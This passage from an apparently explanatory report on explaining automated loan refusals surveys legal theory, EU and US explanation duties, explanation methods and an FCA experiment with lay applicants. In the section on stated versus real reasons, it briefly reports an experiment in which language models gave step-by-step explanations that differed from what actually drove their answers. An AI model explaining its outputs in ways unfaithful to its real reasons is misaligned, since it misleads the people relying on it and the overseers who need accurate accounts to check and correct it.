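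When a model replaces the human decision-maker, most of these benefits disappear. A model doesn't score an applicant more carefully because somebody will have to explain the score. Automatically generated text probably can't show anyone respect. The tools usually produce clues for an expert to follow up, which don't help a lay person prepare an appeal.

Explanations still boost the system's authority, and this worries Wasserman Rozen and colleagues most. People tend to trust a system that comes with explanations, and an explanation that makes them trust bad decisions is worse than none. A lender who can choose among several explanations will also prefer the one that looks best. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a review of several decades of research, up to 2017, in which work on making systems transparent had levelled off or declined while work on trust and persuasion had grown sharply.

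This argument is strong for documents given to applicants but much weaker for work inside the laboratory. A developer who uses h to stop the model lending to people with no income has improved the bank's decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence developers and auditors in this way, but want evidence that they do. They also advise regulators to go "right to the source" in some circumstances and examine the system itself, its data and its life cycle, which is close to what supporters of internal evidence want.

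### The standard people already meet

An earlier group was more hopeful. *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, by a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, reviewed what the law asks when people have to explain their decisions. It found that the occasions vary a great deal but the content is fairly constant. A useful explanation answers at least one of three questions, and the bank could answer all of them about the loan:

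- **What were the main factors?** Debt and income, acting together.
- **Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?** Yes. The applicant would have got the loan with a debt of 17.5 or less.
- **Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently?** With the same debt, someone with an income of 35 scores 40 and gets the loan, while someone with an income of 34 scores 38 and doesn't.

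The bank can find all of this by running the model on different inputs. The working group concluded that such explanations should generally be technically feasible for AI systems, though sometimes burdensome.

The group wanted an explanation only when a decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there was some reason to suspect one. A lender who refused a loan without checking the applicant's credit report probably owes an explanation, but a gambler who wins at roulette does not owe the casino one.

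These three questions concern how inputs affected an output, so a bank could answer them without giving a justification in Górski's sense. To justify its decision, it would also have to explain why it is right to penalise debt above half of income.

### What contesting a decision is for

In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) show that how faithful an explanation must be to let someone contest a decision depends on why people should be able to contest decisions at all. They write about people whose judges use AI tools, but a refused applicant is in a similar position. They compare four theories.

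Under the law-and-economics theory, drawn from Richard Posner, procedures should minimize the combined cost of errors and of the procedures themselves. An explanation is worth its cost if it catches enough mistakes, and an unfaithful one will catch few. Ronald Dworkin's theory also puts the outcome first, but as a matter of right. Someone with the law on their side is entitled to win even if society as a whole is worse off, so an explanation has to help them find the actual error.

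Dignitarian theories hold that people should be able to argue, as rational agents, about decisions that affect them. Plausible reasons may be enough for this, because litigants have always argued with the reasons a judge gives rather than with whatever caused the judge's opinion. Relational theories hold that authorities should treat people as equals, which includes listening to them even when nothing they say can change the result. On this view, an explanation must above all be understandable, and again it may not need to be faithful to what caused the decision.

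The claim that applicants need only reasons is fairly secure if the purpose of contesting a decision is to let them take part in it, but much less secure if the purpose is to catch errors. An applicant whose bank has confused their debts with someone else's presumably cares most about the error.

Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer a relational theory, but they also demand correct outcomes. They worry that a friendly, comprehensible and false account of a bad system could become a "procedural sedative". Litigants therefore need explanations that are faithful and specific to their case. They also need practical help, because most people lack the money, time and knowledge to challenge an AI system alone.

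So Metikoš and van Domselaar partly agree with the people who want to look inside models. But they would get faithfulness by using models simple enough to read directly, even if these are sometimes less accurate, rather than by reverse-engineering opaque ones. This may well be the best answer for consumer credit. Górski reports that banks already tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. If the bank's model is the two-line formula with h, explaining a refusal doesn't require mechanistic research.

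### Following the human choices

The other half of the view concerns who has to answer for a decision. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) starts from the fact that somebody has to choose what a machine learning system optimises before it can learn anything. More choices follow, which Hilbert sorts into five layers. The table applies these layers to the loan, assuming the provider trained the model to predict missed payments.

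| Layer | What people choose | In the loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimises | The provider chose to predict missed payments |
| 1. Training | Data, design and corrections | The provider chose which past borrowers to train on, and released a model that lends to people with no income |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, users and safeguards | The bank approved the model and set the cut-off at 40 |
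| 3. Use | Particular instructions and inputs | A loan officer entered a debt of 20 from the credit file |
| 4. Duty of care | Monitoring and correction | The bank's staff looked into the complaint, or didn't |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the conduct is attributable to the party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility follows. Hilbert grades blame as the law already does, from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence.

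Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die chooses the odds but not any particular roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer can foresee that this will occasionally happen and has to design for it or warn people. Similarly, an AI company chooses the process that makes harmful sentences more or less likely, even if it never chose a harmful sentence itself.

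One of Hilbert's examples is a widely used type of health algorithm that gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick White patients. Its designers had used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Responsibility for this disparity lies with that choice, which is visible in the design without studying the algorithm's internal features.

The scheme works well for most versions of the loan dispute. If the credit files were mixed up, the agency is responsible, and perhaps the bank's complaints staff, but the provider is not. (Hilbert has mainly chatbots and social media in mind, so the use layer has to be read a little broadly to include a supplier of data.) Nobody intended the model to lend to people with no income, but a tester could have found this fault with a single trial, so the provider and the bank were both careless.

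The case of the £220,000 earner whom the second model refuses because of k is harder, since training produced k and nobody chose it. Hilbert answers that it is enough for people's choices to have made that kind of output a foreseeable risk, even if nobody intended the particular output. A bank takes that kind of risk when it uses a model on incomes it never tested.

Even an expert who finds k can't tell this customer whose job it was to test the model on high incomes. If the provider blames the bank and the bank says it relied on the provider, the customer can see exactly what happened and still have no remedy, because a court can only order a person or a company to pay. A contract that makes one company responsible for testing would help the customer far more, even if nobody ever found k.

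The scheme's weakness is that it traces responsibility to too many people. Hilbert's slogan is "it takes a village to raise an AI", but an unbroken chain of human choices doesn't show whose choice mattered most. Hilbert admits that each company's share is difficult to prove, and that opacity makes negligence hard to prove because the injured person has to show what the company should have done differently.

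The proposed fix is to presume that a system was defective whenever it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This would help claimants a great deal, but internal evidence would still matter, since a company with good mechanistic evidence would want to use it in its defence. Hilbert, who discloses having given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, regards the presumption as a targeted repair to existing law.

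### When the stated reason isn't the real one

The main objection to relying on reasons is that a bank can write an excellent justification for a refusal that its model produced on other grounds.

Suppose a third model is the same as the first except that it takes 20 points off everyone who lives in a certain district. The refused applicant lives there, so the score is 10 instead of 30. The bank's letter says that the debt is too high, which is true, because the debt alone would have been enough for a refusal. But the letter leaves out the district deduction, which is the part of the decision most worth contesting. If the applicant pays off the whole debt and applies again, the score will be 30 and the bank will refuse again.

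One reply is the double-standard argument from Zerilli and others that human decision-makers hide their real motives too. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe a version of it for courts. A judge who uses an opaque tool doesn't know how it works either, so a litigant who hears the judge's reasons for relying on it can engage with everything the judge considered. That may be fair as far as participation goes. In the district case, though, only the applicant goes without a loan, even though the bank is equally ignorant.

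A better reply is that a justification has to be sound in its own right. If the bank can't give a reason that fits the facts and the law, it should reverse the refusal, whatever went on inside the model. The £220,000 earner with no debts would win on this standard without anyone having to discover k. But the reply doesn't help in the district case, where the bank can give a good reason but the model also used a bad one.

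Checking the stated reason against the model's behaviour does help there. Rerunning the application with the debt removed gives a score of 30, which shows that the letter was misleading. Comparing refusals across districts then reveals the rule. The applicant can't do either check, because they require access to the model and to other people's applications. A regulator or court with the right powers could order both, without needing anyone to examine activations.

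So a reason does have to be faithful, but only in the sense that it must correctly predict what the model would have done if the facts had been different. The bank's letter fails this test. It also fails as a justification under Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' definition, because it leaves out one of the main factors.

Such checks get harder as models get bigger. It is easy to think of what to vary when there are two or three input variables, but with thousands of variables, or with free text, the tester may never try the change that matters. Mechanistic findings are useful here because they could suggest where to look, though the tester would use them rather than the applicant.

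Górski's own plans make the objection more pressing. Górski is working towards software in which a language model would write the justification from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to support it, but acknowledges that language models make things up. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models gave step-by-step explanations that systematically differed from what had driven their answers. A critic of after-the-fact justification would expect problems when a program that took no part in a decision writes a fluent letter explaining it, so a bank that used such software should at least rerun the model that made the decision to check every letter.

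### Where the two views agree, and where they part

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nobody in either camp objects to developers looking inside their models. Both think that explanations made from inputs and outputs can mislead, and that lay people get little from material meant for engineers. Both can accept that finding a cause doesn't settle who has to answer for it. Metikoš and van Domselaar want faithful explanations as much as Kästner and Crook do, and Seth and Sankarapu would leave a complaint about bias to behavioural tests, as Górski presumably would. They part on four points:

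1. **Usefulness to the recipient.** Górski and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues would expect an explanation based on a verified mechanism to give applicants little benefit over plain reasons, or even to do harm if it creates unearned trust. Controlled experiments with lay people can test this.

2. **Legal demand.** Amodei treats opacity as a legal obstacle to using AI for mortgages, whereas Górski reads European consumer credit law as requiring a justification. The wording of the statutes, and what courts have made of it, should show who is closer.

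3. **Reliability of findings.** Supporters of internal evidence believe that mechanistic findings are dependable enough to vouch for a model, or soon will be. Their opponents don't need to deny this, since even a perfect account of h contains no justification. But if the findings often turn out to be wrong or incomplete, they shouldn't be put before an applicant or a judge in any case. The best evidence here is how well the findings have served developers, who can check them by trying a repair.

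4. **Relevance to liability.** On Hilbert's approach, once the parties to a lawsuit agree on what everyone at the bank and the provider did, there should seldom be anything left for the inside of the model to decide, though Hilbert's worry about proving negligence suggests that internal evidence may sometimes be needed to establish what a careful company would have done. To win this point, the supporters of internal evidence have to identify a legal rule under which a mechanistic finding would change the result.

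## What the law says an affected person must be told

The law requires the explanation given to a refused applicant to match what the system did, so a plausible reason is not enough, but it does not require mechanistic detail about the model. These rules come from a few sentences of legislation and two recent rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. To apply them to the worked example, suppose the bank lends in an EU country and the applicant's figures are in euros.

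### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. It had disclosed little more than her score and that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting", and the court ruled against it in 2019.

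The City Council of Vienna was supposed to enforce that ruling but declined, saying the company had already met its duty, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court then noticed that the information given to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal was that she could not afford €10 a month, so the explanation appeared to be false as well as insufficient.

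An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum CK should get: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

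Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. People need that explanation to use two other rights, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. It must therefore be concise and intelligible, and it must let them understand which of their personal data the system used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet that standard. But a company can't avoid this duty by arguing that its system is complicated.

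A purely mechanistic answer, such as a list of a large network's activations or a diagram of a circuit, would therefore fail, though the toy model's two lines might pass because they are so short.

The words "actually applied" are just as important, because they require the explanation to describe how the decision was really made. The CJEU added that if the real assessment of CK differed from the "equal weighting" result, the company must explain how it reached the real one. This doesn't fit well with the idea that an applicant needs only a sound justification. A bank that gives good reasons its model didn't follow has not described the principles it applied. But the judges didn't read Article 15(1)(h) as requiring the company to show that its principles were good, which is what Górski wants from a justification.

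Under the judgment, a national court could also find a counterfactual explanation sufficient for profiling like CK's. Such an explanation tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The judgment doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual will always be enough.

Suppose the earlier model deducts 5 points for the applicant's district instead of 20. The applicant now needs a debt of €16,250 or less, rather than €17,500. A letter giving that figure would be true but would still conceal the deduction, which is a good reason for caution. The duty to make clear which data the system used should expose the deduction, because the model used the applicant's address, which is personal data.

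### Trade secrets go to a judge or an authority

Dun & Bradstreet's secrecy argument only partly succeeded. If a company thinks the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

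Mechanistic evidence would most naturally enter an individual's case through an authority that suspects a false explanation. The authority can already demand all the information it needs for its work, which could include access for an expert to examine the model. The applicant would benefit without having to read any of the evidence, but usually can't check the explanation alone. CK, for example, didn't win a right to the list of other people's scores. A company can still treat such a list as protected information, and the list then goes to the authority or the court first.

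### When a score is itself the decision

The GDPR right is aimed at decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. A credit agency can try to avoid it by arguing that it only calculates a score and the bank decides. The bank can then argue that its staff make the decision and use the score only as advice.

The CJEU closed much of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that people would lose protection if the agency's score were treated as only a preparatory step to the lender's decision, and that in practice a poor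 score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

How much reliance counts as drawing strongly is still open to argument. A bank would presumably have a good case that people decide if its loan officers overturned a third of the model's refusals, but not if they overturned one in a thousand.

The ruling can also change who owes the explanation. If the provider in the loan example runs the model and sells the bank scores that the bank relies on heavily, the provider counts as the decision-maker under the GDPR and has to explain the decision. If the provider only sells software that the bank runs on its own applicants, the duty most likely stays with the bank.

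### Three European rights

Two newer laws add rights that apply even when a decision isn't based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' creditworthiness. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers automated assessments of whether a consumer can afford a loan. As a directive, it takes effect through each country's legislation.

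| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with such effects, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
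| **Who must explain** | The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data | The deployer | The lender |
| **Content** | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision |
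| **Start date** | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026, but with doubts about credit models | 20 November 2026, through national law |

For an ordinary consumer loan, the directive is the easiest to invoke. It applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. It also uses the GDPR's word "logic", so national courts will probably look to the CJEU's judgment in the Austrian case when they interpret the directive, although that judgment concerned only the GDPR.

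Article 86 of the AI Act requires a slightly different explanation, covering what part the system played in the bank's procedure and what the "main elements" of its decision were. The system's role includes whether anyone could have overruled the score, and the main elements should include the bank's cut-off of 40. Reverse-engineering the model would not reveal either of these facts.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, which the directive governs instead. That seems right for most consumer loans but too broad, because the directive excludes mortgages. The GDPR right may not help a mortgage applicant whose case a person really decided, so Article 86 could be that applicant's only European right to an explanation.

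The directive also limits which facts a lender may use. According to Górski's article, lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A deduction for the district where an applicant lives looks hard to defend under that rule. The applicant's best argument about the district may therefore be that the bank shouldn't have used it at all, and to make that argument the applicant only needs to know that the bank used it.

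### What the AI Act's postponement changed

The start date of Article 86 is less certain than the table suggests. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the listed uses, which include credit scoring, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

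Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is postponed. The bank's lawyer could reasonably argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. The applicant's lawyer could reasonably reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to the list, and that the legislators would have named Article 86 if they had meant to delay it.

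The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that keeps its current model could stay outside Article 86 for years. For now, the GDPR and the directive are much safer grounds for a complaint about a loan.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or that it followed its internal policy. The duty covers human and automated decisions alike, so it doesn't depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated.

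Lenders have to tell applicants much less than they would in Europe. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. But the reasons must be the real ones, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

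Regulation B's sample form already lists a suitable reason for the applicant in the worked example, "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is almost h put into words. Finding the right reason is harder when a model combines its inputs in less familiar ways. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed or for all applicants. This works for a traditional scorecard, where each factor earns its own points, but not for the toy model, where the applicant loses points for income and debt jointly. If the lender used SHAP to divide those points between the two factors, the notice would list both factors or only debt, depending on which reference applicant it chose.

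The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, addressed complex models in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, it said that a lender can't excuse itself by claiming its model is too opaque to understand. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so a lender who relies on them must be able to validate their accuracy. In the 2023 circular, it added that a lender can't just tick the nearest box on the sample form if that box doesn't reflect the actual reason.

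The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so anyone citing these circulars should check that they are still in force. Lenders gain little if the circulars are withdrawn, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the circulars only interpreted it.

If Amodei had this duty in mind when he called opacity a legal barrier to using AI for mortgages, he was partly right. A lender may not lawfully use a model for mortgage decisions if it can't identify the principal reasons for a refusal, but it may identify them by testing the model from outside.

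### Scoring explanation methods against the duties

Several researchers have tried to work out which explanation methods would satisfy these laws. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten widely used methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. It scores each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether it leaves out inputs that mattered, whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether someone could manipulate it, then weights the scores by how strongly each article of the AI Act requires each property.

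SHAP, if calculated exactly, gets the top mark both for naming every input that influenced the output and for naming no others. LIME gets 2 for both, and the lowest mark for stability and for resistance to manipulation. DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals, gets the top mark for not naming irrelevant inputs but the lowest for stability. So the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested can vary a great deal between near-identical applicants, or even between two runs for the same applicant. One person might be told to pay off €2,500 of debt, while a neighbour with almost the same finances is told to earn €5,000 more. Both pieces of advice would be correct, but the neighbours might well suspect that the bank had treated them differently.

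These ratings are rough. Sovrano and colleagues got first estimates from ChatGPT, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the numbers only compare the methods and don't prove legal compliance. A top mark for faithfulness also doesn't mean an explanation informs the person the law is meant to protect, since even the exact SHAP values for the toy model would probably mislead the applicant.

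An earlier study by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product liability and company directors' duties. It found that each area of law requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods fell short most in correctness and in estimating how reliable their explanations are. A bank therefore can't rely on one "compliant" explanation tool for every legal purpose.

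Sovrano and colleagues didn't rate any mechanistic methods, so their study can't show whether those would do better. But their analysis of the legal requirements gives some idea. They point out that legal explanations don't have to be purely causal or fully tailored to one person, and may be written for an average customer. A circuit found by patching is a causal account written for specialists, so the hardest requirement for it to meet would be that the recipient can understand it.

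### The bank owes the answer, but the provider has the evidence

The AI Act divides explanation duties between the company that builds an AI system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer), such as a bank. According to Sovrano and colleagues, the provider must write technical documentation covering the system's design, logic, parameters and performance, and must give the deployer instructions on the system's limits and how to interpret its output. The deployer must then explain the decision to the affected person, in principle using the information from the provider.

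Because of the postponement, the provider's duties to document a credit model and instruct the bank don't start until December 2027, and they may never apply to an older model that stays unchanged. The applicant's right to an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive started in November 2026. For at least a year, banks will have to explain assessments without a right under the AI Act to the material that would help them.

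The bank can produce counterfactuals without the provider's help only if it can run the model on changed figures. It can't do this if it only receives a finished score. The bank may also not know everything that went into the score, because some providers add data from other sources or combine several facts into one input variable before running the model.

The bank can solve most of this by contract. It needs:

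- a full list of input variables and their sources;
- permission to rerun past cases with changed figures;
- access to the exact version that made each decision, because an explanation from an updated model may not describe the principles that the bank "actually applied" in March.

None of these requires access to a model's weights or activations. Providers guard those closely and few lenders could interpret them, so if an explanation ever did depend on them, the company legally required to give it would often be unable to.

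### A lawful answer to the refused applicant

Suppose that no loan officer reviewed the application. A letter designed to satisfy both the GDPR and the directive could look like this:

> We have refused your loan application. Our scoring model gave it 30 points, and we lend to applicants who score 40 or more. No member of staff was involved in the decision. The model used only two facts about you: your yearly income of €30,000, from your application form, and your existing debt of €20,000, from a credit agency. It takes points off when someone's debt is more than half of their income. Your debt is €5,000 more than half of your income, which lowered your score by 20 points. Nothing else lowered it. We would have approved your application if your debt had been €17,500 or less, or if your income had been €35,000 or more. This applies to the model we used for your application, which we may change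 before you apply again. Your score will be wrong if either your income or your debt figure is wrong. You can tell us if you think so, give us your view of the decision, and ask a member of staff to review it.

In an American notice, the phrase "excessive obligations in relation to income" could replace the second and third paragraphs. Górski would also want a sentence explaining why the bank thinks the rule is fair. Including one would be wise, though the Austrian judgment doesn't require it. It takes experiments to find out whether people understand such letters or act on them sensibly.

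The bank can write almost all of this without looking inside the model:

| Part of the letter | How the bank can find it out | Knowledge of internals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts used and their sources | Input list and credit file | No |
| The score, the limit of 40 and the lack of human review | The bank's own records | No |
| The debt and income that would have led to approval | Rerunning the model | No |
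| The rule about debt above half of income | Reading the formula, or many reruns | No for this model, possibly for a large one |
| "Nothing else lowered your score" | Reading the formula, or testing every other input | No for this model, possibly for a large one |
| The risk of wrong figures and the right to a review | The bank's procedures | No |

"Nothing else lowered your score" is the riskiest sentence because it claims that something is absent. To check it with thirty input variables, the bank could change each one separately in 30 runs, every pair in another 435 and every group of three in another 4,060, with more runs if it tries several values for each. A computer can do that quickly. Free text, such as the applicant's description of their job, is the exception, and there a mechanistic finding could help to choose the tests. The bank can also leave the sentence out. It has to make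 clear which data it used, but it can do that without claiming that most of them made no difference.

A harder case is a model that reads applicants' bank transactions and infers from pharmacy payments that an applicant is ill. With few exceptions, the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions based on health data. If the bank replaces the pharmacy payments with bookshop payments of the same size and the score rises, it knows that the payments mattered, but not whether the model had inferred an illness from them. Patching an internal feature for illness while leaving the payments unchanged could help answer that, if researchers had found such a feature and checked that it represented illness. The legal question might not depend on the answer, though, because the CJEU held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal sensitive facts can count as sensitive themselves. The pharmacy payments may therefore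 already be health data, whatever the model inferred from them. If the model's inference did matter legally, an expert working for the data protection authority would do the patching, and the applicant would need to be told only that the bank had used their health against them.

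## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge a decision

The letter to the refused applicant would probably satisfy the law, but it only helps if the applicant can use it to tell whether the refusal was wrong. To test this, researchers need decisions they know to be right or wrong, so they can count the mistakes people notice. In one large experiment on lending, people who saw the exact rule behind a decision noticed fewer mistakes than people who didn't.

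### Five credit decisions, explained in four ways

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (*Credit where credit is due*, 2025) ran an experiment with 8,860 UK adults for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Participants imagined applying for a credit card. They read a profile they had to treat as their own, then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision or challenge it, and they earned money for every correct answer.

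Everyone judged the same five decisions, but the researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Data list:** all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants.
- **Key factors:** only the input variables the algorithm considered, with how important each one was and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- **Combined:** the key factors, plus their sources and averages.
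- **Combined plus rule:** the same again, plus the exact rule, for example that the lender rejects anyone with a debt collection account from the last 24 months.

The decisions came from a decision tree, a simple model that sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions. The researchers built it from real credit files to predict missed payments. One acceptance and one refusal were correct. The other three refusals were wrong. In the first, the lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant never had. In the second, the tree used only one debt collection account, ignoring the applicant's income of £180,000. In the third, it used several input variables but not the applicant's income of £280,000.

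The table gives the share of correct judgements in the data-list group, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| Decision | Data list | Key factors | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong refusal: false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
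| Wrong refusal: relied on one variable | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong refusal: ignored relevant data | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The data-list group did best overall. It accepted the correct refusal about as often as the other groups did, so its better result didn't come from challenging every decision. There was one exception: people spotted the false data slightly more often with the key factors or the combined explanation.

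The last column mixes the effect of the rule with that of everything else that differs from the data list. The explanations given to the last two groups differed only in the rule, so comparing those groups isolates its effect. Adding the rule lowered correct judgements by 4 points overall. The drop was 2 points on the false data, 12 on the refusal that relied on one variable and 5 on the refusal that ignored relevant data.

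### Knowing the model better and judging it worse

The people who were worse at noticing when the model was wrong had still learned something true about it from their explanations. When the researchers asked which change to an applicant's profile would most improve the applicant's chances, 67% of the data-list group answered correctly, and the other groups scored 16 to 18 points higher. That isn't surprising, since the data list doesn't show which variables matter most.

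They also felt better informed. In the data-list group, 62% said they had enough information about how the decision was made, compared with 78% of those who saw the rule. Confidence in challenging a decision was 72% in the data-list group and 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the other groups. That result is a little less damning than it sounds, because the question, which appears in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision *if they thought it was wrong*. Someone can rightly feel confident about that and still miss most mistakes. The figures on having enough information are better evidence of a gap between perceived and actual understanding.

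Another comprehension result deserves less weight than the researchers give it. Only 46% of the data-list group chose the right description of the algorithm's role, and the group that saw the rule scored 12 points lower. The right description was that the algorithm compares an applicant with similar people and flags risky cases for staff. But the rule mentioned only the applicant's own figures and ended in "Reject the application", so people who believed it had good reason to choose a different description.

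People who notice a mistake may also need to identify it correctly to get a decision changed. The lender's message warned that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, and participants who challenged a decision had to pick their reason from a list. Among those who challenged the refusal that ignored relevant data, 61% of the data-list group picked the right reason, compared with 44% of the group that saw the rule. Multiplying these rates by the share of each group that challenged the refusal suggests that about 31% of the data-list group and about 14% of the rule group would have sent a challenge with the right reason.

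With false data, however, the combined explanation did better. About 74% of the people who saw it challenged the refusal for the right reason, compared with about 64% of the data-list group. This matters because false data is probably the mistake an applicant is best placed to correct. A shorter list that contains the false entry seems to help people say what is wrong, even if it hardly changes how many object.

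### Why the extra information may have hurt

Belton and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, but say they didn't design the experiment to test either. The first is that a simple error is easier to spot when there is less to read. The key-factors and combined explanations often had fewer figures than the data list, which would explain why people did slightly better on the false data. If so, the advantage could disappear for a model that uses dozens of variables.

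The second is that a rule encourages people to check the wrong thing. Someone who reads that the lender rejects anyone with a debt collection account, and then sees one in the profile, can confirm that the lender followed its rule. They may stop there without asking whether it makes sense to refuse a person who earns £180,000 because of one such account. This fits the results well. A perfectly rational participant could always ignore the rule, so they would never do worse with it than without it. The rule must therefore have changed how people used what they already knew.

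The comparison with the data list isn't entirely fair to the other explanations, though. The data list showed the applicant's £180,000 income next to an average of £43,166, and it included a warning that the algorithm doesn't always consider everything on the list. Together, these nearly reveal the answer in the two harder cases. The other explanations left income out, although participants had seen it in the profile. Comparing the combined explanation with and without the rule avoids this problem, so the 12-point drop is the most convincing result in the study.

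### What this means for the refused applicant

The rule in this experiment was exact, short and written in ordinary words, which is as close to a mechanistic account as a lay person could hope for. An applicant refused by a large network would get a longer and less certain explanation. If people judge worse even with a perfect account of a simple model, supporters of mechanistic explanations for applicants have to say why an imperfect account of a complicated model would do better.

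But the experiment's results are also a problem for people who want applicants to get plain reasons. Participants did worse with the key-factors explanation, which is much like the American notice of principal reasons, than with a bare list of data. The key-factors explanation did not say why the lender's policy was sensible, so it wasn't a justification in Górski's sense. The letter to the refused applicant, which states the model's rule, most resembles the explanation participants did worst with. The bank could try adding a sentence such as "We did not consider your savings or your record as our customer, so tell us if you think we should have." This might restore some of what the data list offered, but it would need to be tested.

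There are several reasons not to take the result too far:

- The applicants were imaginary. Someone who has really been refused a loan knows their own finances, has more at stake and may be more inclined to object whatever the letter says.
- There was no group without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four is better than nothing.
- "Wrong" meant that the refusal didn't match the researchers' own prediction of missed payments. The third wrong refusal concerned someone with a late payment who was using 80% of their credit limit, and a cautious lender might well have refused them despite the income of £280,000.
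- None of the rules was objectionable on its face. A rule that takes 20 points off everyone in a certain district is different, because an applicant who reads it doesn't need to weigh up anything else to see what is wrong. Participants in this experiment had to find fault with rules that sounded reasonable.

The last limit matters most for mechanistic research. The strongest argument for looking inside a model is that it might reveal something nobody would have suspected, and the FCA's experiment included no example of this.

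### Acceptance, trust and better decisions

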